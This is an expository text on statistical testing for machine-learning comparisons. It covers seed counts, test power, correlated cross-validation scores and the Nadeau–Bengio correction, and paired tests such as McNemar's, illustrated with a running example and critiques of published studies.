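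In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran one algorithm under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", on a simulated running task, with five seeds for each name. Welch's test gave p = 0.031 for the difference between them.

One false positive proves little, since 5 per cent of such comparisons should produce one. In that paper's more useful experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test produced false positives slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals, which resamples the observed scores, did so about 10 per cent of the time, because five scores represent the underlying distribution poorly. The researchers suspected that Welch's test exceeded 5 per cent because the scores clustered around two values.

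The same team later compared six tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), using simulated scores and 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. When both methods had normal scores, giving one twice the standard deviation of the other made little difference to the false-positive rates. When one method had normal scores and the other had strongly skewed scores with a larger spread, even the tests that compare means had false-positive rates of about 10 per cent, and the rates stayed too high with large samples. The paper advises against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 seeds.

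Welch's test therefore performs fairly well in these experiments, as long as the scores are independent and not badly skewed. Its low power is the larger problem. In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues also compared two different variants of an algorithm and got p = 0.10 with five seeds each. They calculated that if the true gap were as large as the one they had observed, a one-sided test would miss it 51 per cent of the time with five seeds and 19 per cent with ten. A two-sided test would miss it about two-thirds of the time with five seeds and about a third of the time with ten. When they ran ten seeds each, the difference was significant, with p = 0.0037.

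### A five-seed test and its replication

The same thing happened in a recent computer-vision experiment. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained networks on computer-generated scenes, using a search to find the scenes each network handled worst. They judged each trained network by the largest error that a stronger search could find.

On one task, estimating which way a surface faces, Nugent and Deng's method had a mean worst-case error of 27 degrees over five seeds. Four seeds had errors between 19.1 and 28.3 degrees, and the fifth had an error of 44.3. The three strongest alternatives had mean errors of 37, 38 and 43 degrees. Nugent and Deng compared their method with these using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, and got p-values of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.056. Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations gives roughly 0.10, 0.08 and 0.03,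 which would make the third difference significant at the 0.05 level. With one extreme score in five, neither set of p-values is very reliable.

They then estimated the power of their own test. They divided each method's five scores by their geometric mean, leaving only the relative scatter, and resampled these values with replacement to simulate experiments. In each simulation they multiplied the competitor's errors by 1.5 and ran the Mann–Whitney test. Over 4,000 simulations, averaged over four competitors, the test detected this 1.5-fold difference with a probability of 0.33 at five seeds, 0.69 at ten and 0.84 at 15.

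A replication with 15 seeds gave almost the same mean and standard deviation as before, but this time the method beat every competitor, with all p-values at or below 0.002. It would have been wrong to conclude from five seeds that the methods were tied.

The replication is stronger evidence than the power estimates, which are uncertain because the simulations reuse only five observed scores per method. The simulations in effect assume that the new method fails badly in one run out of five. In the replication, two runs out of 15 had an error above 40 degrees. The assumed 1.5-fold difference is also close to the original results for the three strongest competitors, whose errors were about 1.4 to 1.6 times the new method's, so the calculation comes close to post-hoc power.

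More seeds can also remove an apparent difference. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a study of models built from random resamples of their training data, compares results from three seeds with averages over 100. Several patterns that appeared with three seeds vanished or reversed in the averages. The published comparison covers selected cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

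### When repeats are expensive

The cost of a run does not change how much evidence it provides, though the usual objection to 15 runs of a large model is that nobody can afford them. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three to five seeds per size for models with up to 64 million parameters, and one to three for those with 163 million and 431 million. Some of its experiments with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters are single runs. Using fewer repeats for larger models is a reasonable way to spend a budget, but it leaves less evidence about those models.

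Researchers can get more from a few expensive runs by estimating the noise from other data. Chanin (2026) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* for sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's internal activity into simpler features. He ran each benchmark five times on one fixed autoencoder, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, two autoencoders with one score each must differ by more than 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided). If the true standard deviation were known, the threshold would be 2.77 times that value.

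The thresholds vary widely. On a benchmark that averages over 113 data sets, two scores need to differ by only 0.008 in accuracy. The threshold is 0.086, against an average score of only 0.351, on a benchmark that tests whether removing features also removes a misleading correlation. Thresholds fall with more seeds, but less than the paper suggests. The paper gives roughly 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, while its own formula yields 2.27s and 1.46s, as in the table above.

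These thresholds cover only noise in the evaluation. In a separate experiment, Chanin trained four similar variants of an autoencoder with three training seeds each. On several benchmarks, a different variant ranked first with each seed. A researcher comparing training methods therefore needs to measure the variation between training runs.

Researchers can also pool the variances of several methods, which gives a steadier estimate if the methods are equally variable. In the running example, pooling A, B and D gives a standard deviation of 0.71 with 12 degrees of freedom. The one-point gap between A and B then has p = 0.045, so B is no longer tied with A. If the team also includes C, the pooled standard deviation rises to 1.39 and the gap is far from significant. The team has to decide which methods to pool before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could choose the pool that gives the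 result it prefers.

A team that starts with three seeds and adds more until p falls below 0.05 will produce too many false positives, because each new test adds another chance of one. Card and colleagues note that researchers can always reach significance this way if they keep adding runs. The team should fix the number of runs in advance or use a stopping rule designed for repeated testing.

### What three repeats can support

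A paper with three repeats per method can report a large difference if the gap exceeds 2.27 standard deviations and the test's assumptions hold. The test is then as valid as one with more repeats. The paper should give the confidence interval with the gap, because the estimate is imprecise and probably too high, since it was large enough to pass a significance test.

A non-significant result can be evidence against a large gap between two methods, but not against a small one. In the running example, the first three seeds of A and D give an interval from −0.5 to 3.2 points for A's advantage. The team could say that D is unlikely to be better than A by more than half a point, but could not call the two methods equal.

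Three repeats give almost no information about how often training fails. A method that fails in half of its runs will produce three good runs in a row one time in eight. With so few scores, a paper can print them all. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does this for its four seeds, and states that four runs are too few to show reliably how training runs vary in general. It adds that its intervals omit the uncertainty from having only 31 test photographs, which more seeds would not reduce.

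*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) is also open about the limits of its three seeds. It pairs runs by seed and reports the average difference between methods, with intervals based on the t cut-off of 4.30 for three differences. It also notes that one of its tests, which uses only the direction of each difference, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds.

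A team with a fixed budget can also compare fewer methods and repeat each one more often. Twelve runs allow three repeats for each of four methods or six for each of two. The smallest significant gap between two methods is 2.27 standard deviations with three repeats and 1.29 with six. If the team picks the two methods using validation data, the final comparison on the test set remains fair.

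## Repeats that share a test set or training data

All 20 models in the running example are tested on the same 200 items, so adding seeds doesn't show how the results would vary on another 200. A researcher can vary the test items by splitting the data again and retraining, but then the repeats share training examples, which makes the usual standard error too small.

### More seeds on the same items

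The A–B gap has a standard error of 0.5 points from seed variation. Running more seeds reduces this error but not the error from testing on only 200 items, which is about 3.1 points for A's accuracy alone. The error from the limited number of items is smaller for the gap, but it disappears only if the two methods do equally well on every item.

As the team adds seeds, the two means converge to the methods' average accuracies on these 200 items. Those averages will almost never be equal, even if the methods are equally accurate over all future items, because some items suit one method and some the other, and a sample of 200 will usually contain slightly too many of one kind. The gap therefore converges to a nonzero value while its standard error keeps shrinking, so t grows without limit and p falls towards zero.

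In the table below, only the number of seeds changes. The one-point gap and the spreads of A and B stay the same. The last column describes a different pair of methods that have the same spread between seeds but are equally accurate over all future items. It assumes that their gap varies between sets of 200 items with a standard deviation of just one point.

| Seeds per method | Standard error of the gap from seeds | t for a one-point gap | p | Significant results for two equally accurate methods |
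|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.0003 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 8.9 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 83% |

With 100 seeds per method, a researcher would find a significant difference between two equally good methods in 83 per cent of experiments. The t-test is still correct for a claim about these 200 items only, where its false-positive rate is 5 per cent in every row. The mistake is to read the p-value as evidence about new items, which is more likely to mislead as the team runs more seeds.

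### Ten seeds against a single score

Koa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis*, tested ten seeds of their model, VTA, against one fixed score for the closest competitor, CALF. Both forecasters are built on language models. VTA forecasts share prices over the next ten trading days. A language model first reasons in words about indicators such as moving averages, and a forecasting model then uses the result.

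On a standard set of 88 US stocks, VTA had a mean squared error of 0.06661 over the ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.00054. CALF's error was 0.06737. Koa and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the mean of one group with a constant μ₀:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n)

This gave t = −4.42 and a one-sided p of 0.0008. The t value was −20.04 for the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large errors.

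This test treats CALF's score as a constant, as Petersen and colleagues did with a competitor's mean errors, so it leaves out the noise in CALF's training. If the score came from a single run, and CALF varies between seeds as much as VTA does, the standard error should be s√(1/10 + 1), which is 3.3 times larger. The equal spread is a guess, but a reasonable one, because VTA's forecasting component follows CALF's design. With that standard error, the t for the squared error shrinks to −1.3 and p rises to 0.11. More seeds for VTA would hardly help, because even with thousands, CALF's single run would contribute 0.00054 to the standard error and t would stay near −1.4.

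The difference in absolute error remains significant after the same adjustment (t = −6.0, p ≈ 0.0001), so VTA very probably has a lower absolute error than CALF on these stocks and dates.

Neither calculation shows how the models compare on other stocks or dates, because all ten runs forecast the same prices. Better evidence comes from three further sets of Chinese, European and US stocks, where VTA's squared error was 6, 2 and 5 per cent lower than CALF's. All three sets cover 2024, so they are not independent tests.

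The results table also makes VTA look better on the first set of stocks than it was on average. VTA's figures there match the best of its ten runs, the run that Koa and colleagues selected for all their later evaluations. The best run's squared error is 2.1 per cent lower than CALF's, while the average run's is 1.1 per cent lower.

### Scores from overlapping training sets

A researcher needs more than one test set to learn how scores vary between test items. When data is limited, researchers usually reuse it. One method is to split the data at random several times, for example by training on 80 per cent of the examples and testing on the rest, with a new draw each time. Another is k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, and tests on each fold once after training on the others.

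The training sets within one cross-validation overlap, but the test sets do not. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share 80 per cent of the whole data set. With repeated random splits, both the training sets and the test sets overlap.

Even training sets with no examples in common can produce related scores if they come from the same data. Dietterich illustrates this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the class of the closest training point. Suppose the data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, and a researcher trains a model on each half of the data and tests it on the other half. If the whole small cluster lands in one half, both scores fall. The model trained without the small cluster misclassifies all of it, and the other model may misclassify some points from the large cluster. If the small cluster is split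 evenly between the halves, both scores rise.

Dietterich measured how often five tests find a difference between equally good methods. In his simulations, two artificial methods had the same overall error rate, but each made more of its mistakes on a different half of the population. A test set that happened to contain too many items from one half therefore favoured one method. He then repeated the measurement for most of the tests with real learning algorithms.

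Dietterich compared five tests in simulations. The paired t-test on repeated random splits, the most popular test in machine learning at the time, had such a high false-positive rate that he left it out of the later experiments and concluded that researchers should never use it. He concluded the same about a test that treats two error rates from one test set as independent. That test had a high false-positive rate in some situations. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation was the most powerful of the five, but its false-positive rate was somewhat too high.

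Two tests had acceptable rates. One was McNemar's test, which needs only one training run per method and counts the test items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The other was a new test, 5×2 cross-validation. It divides the data into two random halves five times, and each time trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two differences in error rate per division, and their variance is s_i² for division i. The test statistic is

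t = p₁ / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5]

where p₁ is the very first of the ten differences. Dietterich treats it as having a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

Dietterich put only one of the ten differences in the numerator because, in early experiments with ordinary cross-validation, the correlation between folds sometimes pushed the average difference far from its true value, and this caused the false positives. The resulting estimate of the difference is noisier and comes from models that train on only half the data. He recommends 5×2 cross-validation for methods that a researcher can run ten times, and McNemar's test for methods that can run only once.

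### Correcting the standard error

The spread among correlated scores does not show how correlated they are. For J scores with variance σ² and correlation ρ between every pair, the earlier formula for the variance of the mean can be written as

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

but the sample variance s², which the t-test uses, has an expected value of σ²(1 − ρ). An error that raises all the scores by the same amount moves the mean and leaves s² unchanged. With only one data set, the researcher can't tell that shared error apart from good performance.

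Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased (right on average) for every distribution of the data. They also warned that simple estimators can grossly underestimate the variance, and their numerical experiments confirmed this. A researcher therefore has to make an assumption about the correlation.

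Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed one for repeated random splits. Dividing the variance of the mean by the expected value of s² gives

1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

Multiplying s² by this factor would give an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean if ρ were known. The ordinary t-test multiplies s² by 1/J, which is correct only when ρ is zero.

To approximate ρ, Nadeau and Bengio assume that a model's error on an item depends on the item and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two scores are then correlated only because their test sets have items in common. With 80/20 splits, a fifth of the items in one test set also appear in another on average, so ρ is 0.2. In general, ρ is n_test/(n_train + n_test), and the factor becomes

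1/J + n_test/n_train

With five 80/20 splits, this replaces 0.20 with 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, which makes the variance 2.25 times larger and the standard error 1.5 times larger.

In a separate, invented example, two methods differ by 1.0 point on average over five random 80/20 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7. The ordinary paired t-test gives a standard error of 0.31, a t of 3.2 and a p-value of 0.03. The correction raises the standard error to 0.47, which lowers t to 2.1 and raises the p-value to 0.10.

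The correction matters more as the number of splits grows, because the term n_test/n_train does not change. The last column of the table shows the false-positive rate of the uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level if Nadeau and Bengio's assumption holds exactly and the differences are normally distributed.

| 80/20 splits | Ordinary factor, 1/J | Corrected factor | Increase in standard error | False positives without the correction |
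|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.5 times | 14% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.9 times | 26% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 2.7 times | 45% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 5.1 times | 70% |

Nadeau and Bengio tried the correction on a letter-recognition task. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a pool of 20,000 and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier that they had weakened to match the tree. At the 10 per cent level, the ordinary t-test on 15 random splits had what they call a "ridiculously high" false-positive rate. With nine-tenths of the data used for training, the corrected test's rate was usually close to 10 per cent or slightly below it. The corrected test was also more powerful than 5×2 cross-validation, even when they discarded 40 per cent of the data to make the two tests comparable. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

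They also proposed a more conservative test, which repeatedly splits the data in half, runs the whole comparison on each half, and estimates the variance from how much the two results differ. It had about the same power but needed five to ten times as much computation, so the simple correction is usually the better choice.

### Whether the correction is too strict

Nadeau and Bengio call their value for ρ a "naive surrogate", and it can be too high or too low. Models trained on different data make different mistakes. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much precision extra splits provide in practice. Their "sample gain" is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of the repeated splits.

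If the Nadeau–Bengio value of ρ were right, the gain with a 20 per cent test set would be 4.2 after 20 splits and could not exceed 5 with any number of splits. Eve and colleagues found gains of up to about 11 after 20 splits on real data, including tissue scans and language tasks. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and 15 for a method that uses random features.

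A gain above five means repeated splitting gives more precision than testing one model on the entire data set. This is possible because several models are tested on each item, and averaging over them removes some of the noise in any one model's mistakes. The comparison with the formula is not exact, since the sample gain leaves out the variation in true quality between trained models. The sample gain also describes the score of a single method, while a t-test concerns the difference between two methods' scores.

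Eve and colleagues conclude that researchers should "split repeatedly", and they provide a statistic, calculated from the first few splits, that helps predict whether more would be worthwhile. Their results suggest that the Nadeau–Bengio correction is too strict for some methods, but do not justify using the ordinary standard error, which assumes no correlation. Repeated splits make the mean more precise, but by less than the factor 1/J implies.

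### Five-by-five cross-validation

Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for pharmaceutical companies, wrote guidelines for comparing machine learning methods in drug discovery, *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers should never compare methods on a single split, which they liken to a laboratory experiment with only one replicate.

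For data sets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, they recommend five-by-five cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into five folds, trains each method five times, holding out a different fold each time, and repeats this with four new divisions. Every method uses the same folds and gets 25 scores. A repeated-measures analysis of variance then accounts for the shared folds, and Tukey's test compares the methods in pairs. If the methods need tuning, the researcher sets aside part of each training set for it.

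Using five folds is a compromise. With many folds, the training sets are nearly identical, so the scores are strongly correlated and the test produces false positives. With two folds, as in Dietterich's test, the two training sets in each division don't overlap, but each model learns from only half the data. Ash and colleagues note that Dietterich's simulations used data sets of just 300 examples, and they consider his test underpowered for the larger sets common today. They still favour two folds below 500 molecules, and above 100,000 they accept a single split if repeated cross-validation would take too much computation.

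They treat the 25 scores as "sufficiently independent" for the statistical test and apply no correction. In their supporting experiment, five-by-five cross-validation came reasonably close to a nested procedure that is more accurate but needs much more computation, and it estimated the variance better than 5×2 cross-validation and McNemar's test did.

There is still reason for caution, because the Nadeau–Bengio correction would make the standard error of 25 scores 2.7 times as large. The correction is only a rough guide here, since Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, whose test sets can overlap, while the five test sets within one cross-validation do not. It also assumes that the choice of training examples makes no difference. If that were true, every complete cross-validation would have the same mean, because each one tests every molecule exactly once, and the last 20 scores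 would add nothing to the first five. Scores from real methods fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and they are closer to the extreme when the method changes little with its training data.

A difference that stays significant after the correction is convincing on either view. If a difference is significant only without the correction, the conclusion depends on how far the 25 scores are independent, and the paper should state this.

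### How often a single split finds the leader

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on the split. The study compared 11 methods on 22 public data sets about how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes drugs, and how toxic the drugs are. The data sets contain between 475 and 13,094 compounds. One method was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and the other ten used neural networks, either singly or in ensembles of ten.

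They divided each data set into five folds in ten ways, keeping chemically similar compounds together, and trained every method with five seeds on each fold. This gave 250 scores per method and data set and required about 1.8 million model fits. They then used subsets of these results to see what a researcher would have concluded from fewer fits.

Comparisons using one seed and one held-out fold agreed with the full study on which method had the best average rank over the data sets only 37.2 per cent of the time on the main metric (each benchmark's usual performance measure). Agreement was 20.4 per cent for the Brier score, which measures the quality of predicted probabilities, and 39.2 per cent for a score that measures the quality of prediction intervals.

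Those figures partly reflect how close the best methods were. On the main metric, an ensemble of neural networks led with an average rank of 2.73, followed by another ensemble at 3.20. The full study could not distinguish the leader from any of the other four ensembles. Picking the wrong ensemble in a small evaluation would therefore often have been a harmless mistake, but announcing it as the best method would still have been wrong.

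The study also tested the choice that the team in the running example faces. With five training runs per method, a researcher can run five seeds on one fold or one seed on each of five folds. Fredsgaard and colleagues found that the complete cross-validation, the only option that changes the compounds in the test set, reproduced the full study's ranking more closely.

Tuning was just as sensitive to the split. The researchers chose settings for LightGBM from 32 candidates by averaging over five validation folds. In the median data set, tuning on a single validation fold gave the same settings only 19.2 per cent of the time, and 17.8 per cent for the basic neural network. Two methods that are equally good when well tuned can therefore score differently because one had a luckier validation set.

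Even 250 scores do not measure how well the methods would perform on new compounds, because all ten divisions use the same molecules. Fredsgaard and colleagues state that the variation between divisions measures sensitivity to the division, not the uncertainty from sampling new compounds. For their tests on individual data sets, they average the scores across seeds and folds within each division, which leaves ten scores per method. This removes the dependence between folds of the same division, but the ten averages still come from the same compounds.

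### When the test set cannot change

Sometimes a researcher can resample the training data but has to keep one test set. *QT-Net* (Martínez Crespo, Ribes and colleagues, 2026) predicts properties of individual atoms, such as how many electrons belong to each. The team wanted to test its models on atoms in chemical surroundings absent from the training data. Some surroundings tend to occur in the same molecules, so there were very few ways to hold some out without leaking information about them. The team therefore kept one test set of 5,840 molecules, ran a five-by-five cross-validation on the rest, and scored all 25 models of each type on atoms from that test set.

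The 25 scores therefore shared a test set and much of their training data. Martínez Crespo and colleagues averaged the five folds of each repeat and compared the models using five averages for each. These averages differ only in how the molecules were split into folds and in the randomness of training, so their spread doesn't measure how the results would change with other test molecules. Martínez Crespo and colleagues accordingly describe their comparisons as "conditional on the chosen holdout" and do not claim that one type of model is better in general.

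A single time split puts a researcher in the same position. She can change the seed or resample the examples from before the cut-off date, but she can't swap them with test items without training on data from after the cut-off. Five-fold cross-validation by date doesn't avoid the problem, because if she tests on each of five successive periods in turn, only the last has a training set made up entirely of earlier data.

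The Nadeau–Bengio correction can't fix the standard error either. When every repeat has the same test set, the correction's assumption implies that the correlation between repeats, ρ, is 1, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is infinite. The spread between repeats contains no information about the error from the choice of items, so no multiple of that spread can estimate the error. The team has one cut-off and one set of 200 later items, so it cannot use resampled splits to measure how its scores would vary on other items.

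## Paired tests on items and on repeats

The team can use the results on individual items to judge how a comparison would turn out on other items. One run of A and one run of B give 200 pairs of results, one per item. A paired test uses the difference within each pair. It needs no second test set, and it usually has a smaller standard error than a test that treats the two lists of results as unrelated.

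### What pairing removes

Let A and B be the two models' scores on one item, and let μ_A and μ_B be their averages over all the items that could have been in the test. The variance of A − B is the average value of

[(A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B)]² = (A − μ_A)² + (B − μ_B)² − 2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)

The first two terms average to the two variances, and the product in the last term averages to the covariance, so

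Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both models tend to succeed on the same items and fail on the same items. An unpaired test sets it to zero.

Williams writes each model's loss on an item as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the item and a remainder. The item's effect is its general difficulty, which is the same for both models, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels it. The remainder, which includes any tendency of one model to do unusually badly on particular items, does not cancel.

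In the running example, A's fifth run gets 149 of the 200 items right and B's third run gets 147. These scores match the two methods' means.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 138 | 11 | 149 |
| A wrong | 9 | 42 | 51 |
| Total | 147 | 53 | 200 |

If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0, the variances are 0.745 × 0.255 = 0.190 for A and 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.195 for B. Without the covariance, the standard error of the gap is √(0.385/200), or 4.4 points.

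Both models are right on 69 per cent of the items. If their successes were independent, the figure would be 0.745 × 0.735, or 54.8 per cent. The difference between the two figures is the covariance, 0.142. The variance of A − B is the sum of the models' variances minus twice the covariance, or 0.385 − 0.285 = 0.100, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.100/200), or 2.2 points. Pairing halves the standard error, and an unpaired test would need four times as many items to do the same.

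The same variance can be calculated from the items on which the models disagree. If q_A is the share of items that only A gets right and q_B the share that only B gets right, the variance is q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)², which here is 0.055 + 0.045 − 0.0001. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would disagree on about 77 items, while A and B disagree on only 20.

### The paired t-test and McNemar's test

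The paired t-test takes the mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d of the n differences and computes

t = d̄ / (s_d/√n)

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It does not require the two models to have equal variances. It does require the differences to be independent of each other, which is doubtful for items that arrive in the same week, and their mean to be roughly normal. For A and B, t is 1.0/2.2 = 0.45 and p is 0.66.

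Williams advises against the paired t-test for right-or-wrong scores, because each difference can only be −1, 0 or 1 and therefore can't come from a normal distribution. The test still works reasonably well when the models disagree on many items, because the mean difference is then close to normal, but with few disagreements its p-value can be too small. If A alone were right on five items and B alone on none, the test would give p = 0.025, but if the models were equally accurate, five disagreements would all favour the same model 6 per cent of the time.

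McNemar's test uses the coin-toss calculation. It ignores the items on which the models agree. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the number of disagreements in A's favour should behave like the number of heads in 20 tosses. The probability of 11 or more heads is 0.41, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 0.82. For larger counts, an approximate version compares

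(|n_A − n_B| − 1)² / (n_A + n_B)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where n_A and n_B are the two counts of disagreements. Here the statistic is 1/20 = 0.05, which also gives p = 0.82. Without the −1, a correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts, the statistic would be 0.2, the square of the paired t.

With 20 disagreements, the split has to be at least 15 to 5 for a significant result, which is a gap of five points. An unpaired test would require a gap of about 8.6 points.

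Both paired tests need a score for each item. Some measures produce only one number for the whole test set. One example is the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. To compare two such areas, Williams recommends DeLong's test or a bootstrap that resamples the items and recalculates the measure for both models each time.

### How much pairing gains

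Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which is paired, to machine-learning researchers in 1998. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced paired error bars to language model evaluation, where most papers reported scores without any error bars. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Papers that compare models should report the difference in score for each pair of models, its paired standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores.

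If the two models' scores have equal variances and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example mistakenly gives a reduction of only a third at that correlation, from 1/6 to 1/9. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so Miller's formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. The mistake carries over into the paper's estimate that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap with 80 per cent power. The corrected figure is about 730.

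By the same sample-size formula, the team in the running example would need about 7,800 items with a paired test and 30,000 with an unpaired one to detect a true gap of one point between A and B with 80 per cent power. At ten items a week, 7,800 items would take 15 years to arrive.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the gain from pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, and this randomness limits what pairing can do. Two models may find the same questions hard, but the luck of one model's answer has nothing to do with the luck of the other's, so it doesn't cancel. Averaging many answers to each question removes it. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

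| Method | Standard error of the gap, in points | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work much better together than either does alone. Wang also compared two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. When the results were paired by task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5.

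All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, so the gains may differ for other kinds of score. Pairing alone can help more with classifiers that always give the same answer to the same item, since they lack this randomness.

### When to pair runs by seed

The team could also pair runs of A and B by seed number. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard error is 0.71/√5 = 0.32, so t is 3.16 with four degrees of freedom and p is 0.03. The unpaired test on the same ten scores gave a p of 0.08, so switching to the paired test would remove B from the methods tied for best.

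The p-value falls because the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.6 across seeds. That correlation could easily be luck, since 21 of the 120 ways to match A's five scores with B's give a correlation of at least 0.6. The team therefore needs a reason, apart from the scores, to expect a given seed to affect both methods similarly.

Pairing runs by seed makes sense if the seed controls something both methods use, such as which examples go into the validation set or the order of the training data. An unlucky validation split could then lower both scores. Using the same seed number does not guarantee that the methods share the same split or order. If A has more parameters than B, initializing A uses more random numbers, and the two methods may then shuffle the data differently unless the program has a separate generator for shuffling. *CellScientist* (2026), on predicting how cells respond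 to drugs and other interventions, pairs two different architectures over five matched seeds but warns that "architectures retain their own stochastic operations".

Sharing seeds can make a very large difference when the seed controls almost all the randomness. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) studied a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. The seed set the starting conditions, the random events and the randomness in learning. Over 22 seeds, outcomes with and without the basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one version, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the 0-to-1 Gini scale. The paired 95 per cent interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

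Sharma's explanation is that learning settles into one of a few types of tax policy, and the seed largely determines which one. Two neural networks trained on a fixed data set may have much less in common.

With few seeds, pairing can also widen the confidence interval, because the paired t-test has only half the degrees of freedom of the unpaired test. With five seeds, this raises the cut-off for t from 2.31 to 2.78. Sharma writes that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero, but that is true only of the variance. If the methods are equally variable, pairing narrows the interval only when the correlation is above roughly 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten. A negative correlation makes the paired interval wider still.

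The team must also choose the pairing before it sees the scores. Of the 120 possible pairings, 27 give a p-value below 0.05. If the team sorted both lists and paired the scores in order, every difference would be one point, the standard deviation of the differences would be zero and t would be infinite. An arbitrary pairing chosen in advance keeps the false-positive rate at 5 per cent but reduces power. Running both the paired and unpaired tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the rate above 5 per cent.

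Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends pairing by seed for small improvements. The seed fixes the initial parameters, the shuffling and the random changes to training images. Pairing suits Du's experiments because the two versions of each model differ only in details of training. In one test on classifying news headlines, three seeds gave an average gain of 1.03 points. Welch's test gave p = 0.003, and a paired test that flips the signs of the differences gave p = 0.24. With only three pairs, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value much below 0.25, so the higher p-value doesn't show that pairing weakened the evidence.

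Du's check for false positives also shows little, because it compares a model with an identical copy trained on the same seeds. The two runs are the same computation, so every difference is exactly zero and no test could have found one. A useful check has to compare runs of the same method that use different seeds.

### One test set and several runs

*Atom-JEPA*, the molecular-property paper from October 2026, is hard to classify because its design can count as paired or unpaired, depending on whether scores are matched by run or by item. On two of its three sets of benchmarks, each repeat was a fold with its own test molecules, and Petersen and colleagues matched the models' scores by fold. On the third, which is split by date, they treated the comparison as "unpaired due to using the same test set each run".

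Calling the runs "unpaired" is reasonable, because one model's second run has no more in common with another model's second run than with that model's third, unless their seeds are related. But the reason Petersen and colleagues give is misleading, because a shared test set makes it possible to pair results by molecule. For each molecule, they could average each model's error over its runs, subtract one average from the other, and apply a paired t-test to the differences.

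They had the data to do this. They calculated correlations between the models' errors on individual molecules to find out whether the models made different mistakes, and these averaged between 0.68 and 0.79 on the date-split test set. Those figures are for signed errors, which distinguish predictions that are too high from those that are too low. The benchmark uses absolute errors, which are less strongly correlated. If the signed errors are normally distributed around zero, the correlations between absolute errors would be about 0.4 to 0.6, and pairing by molecule would remove roughly half the variance of a gap between two models.

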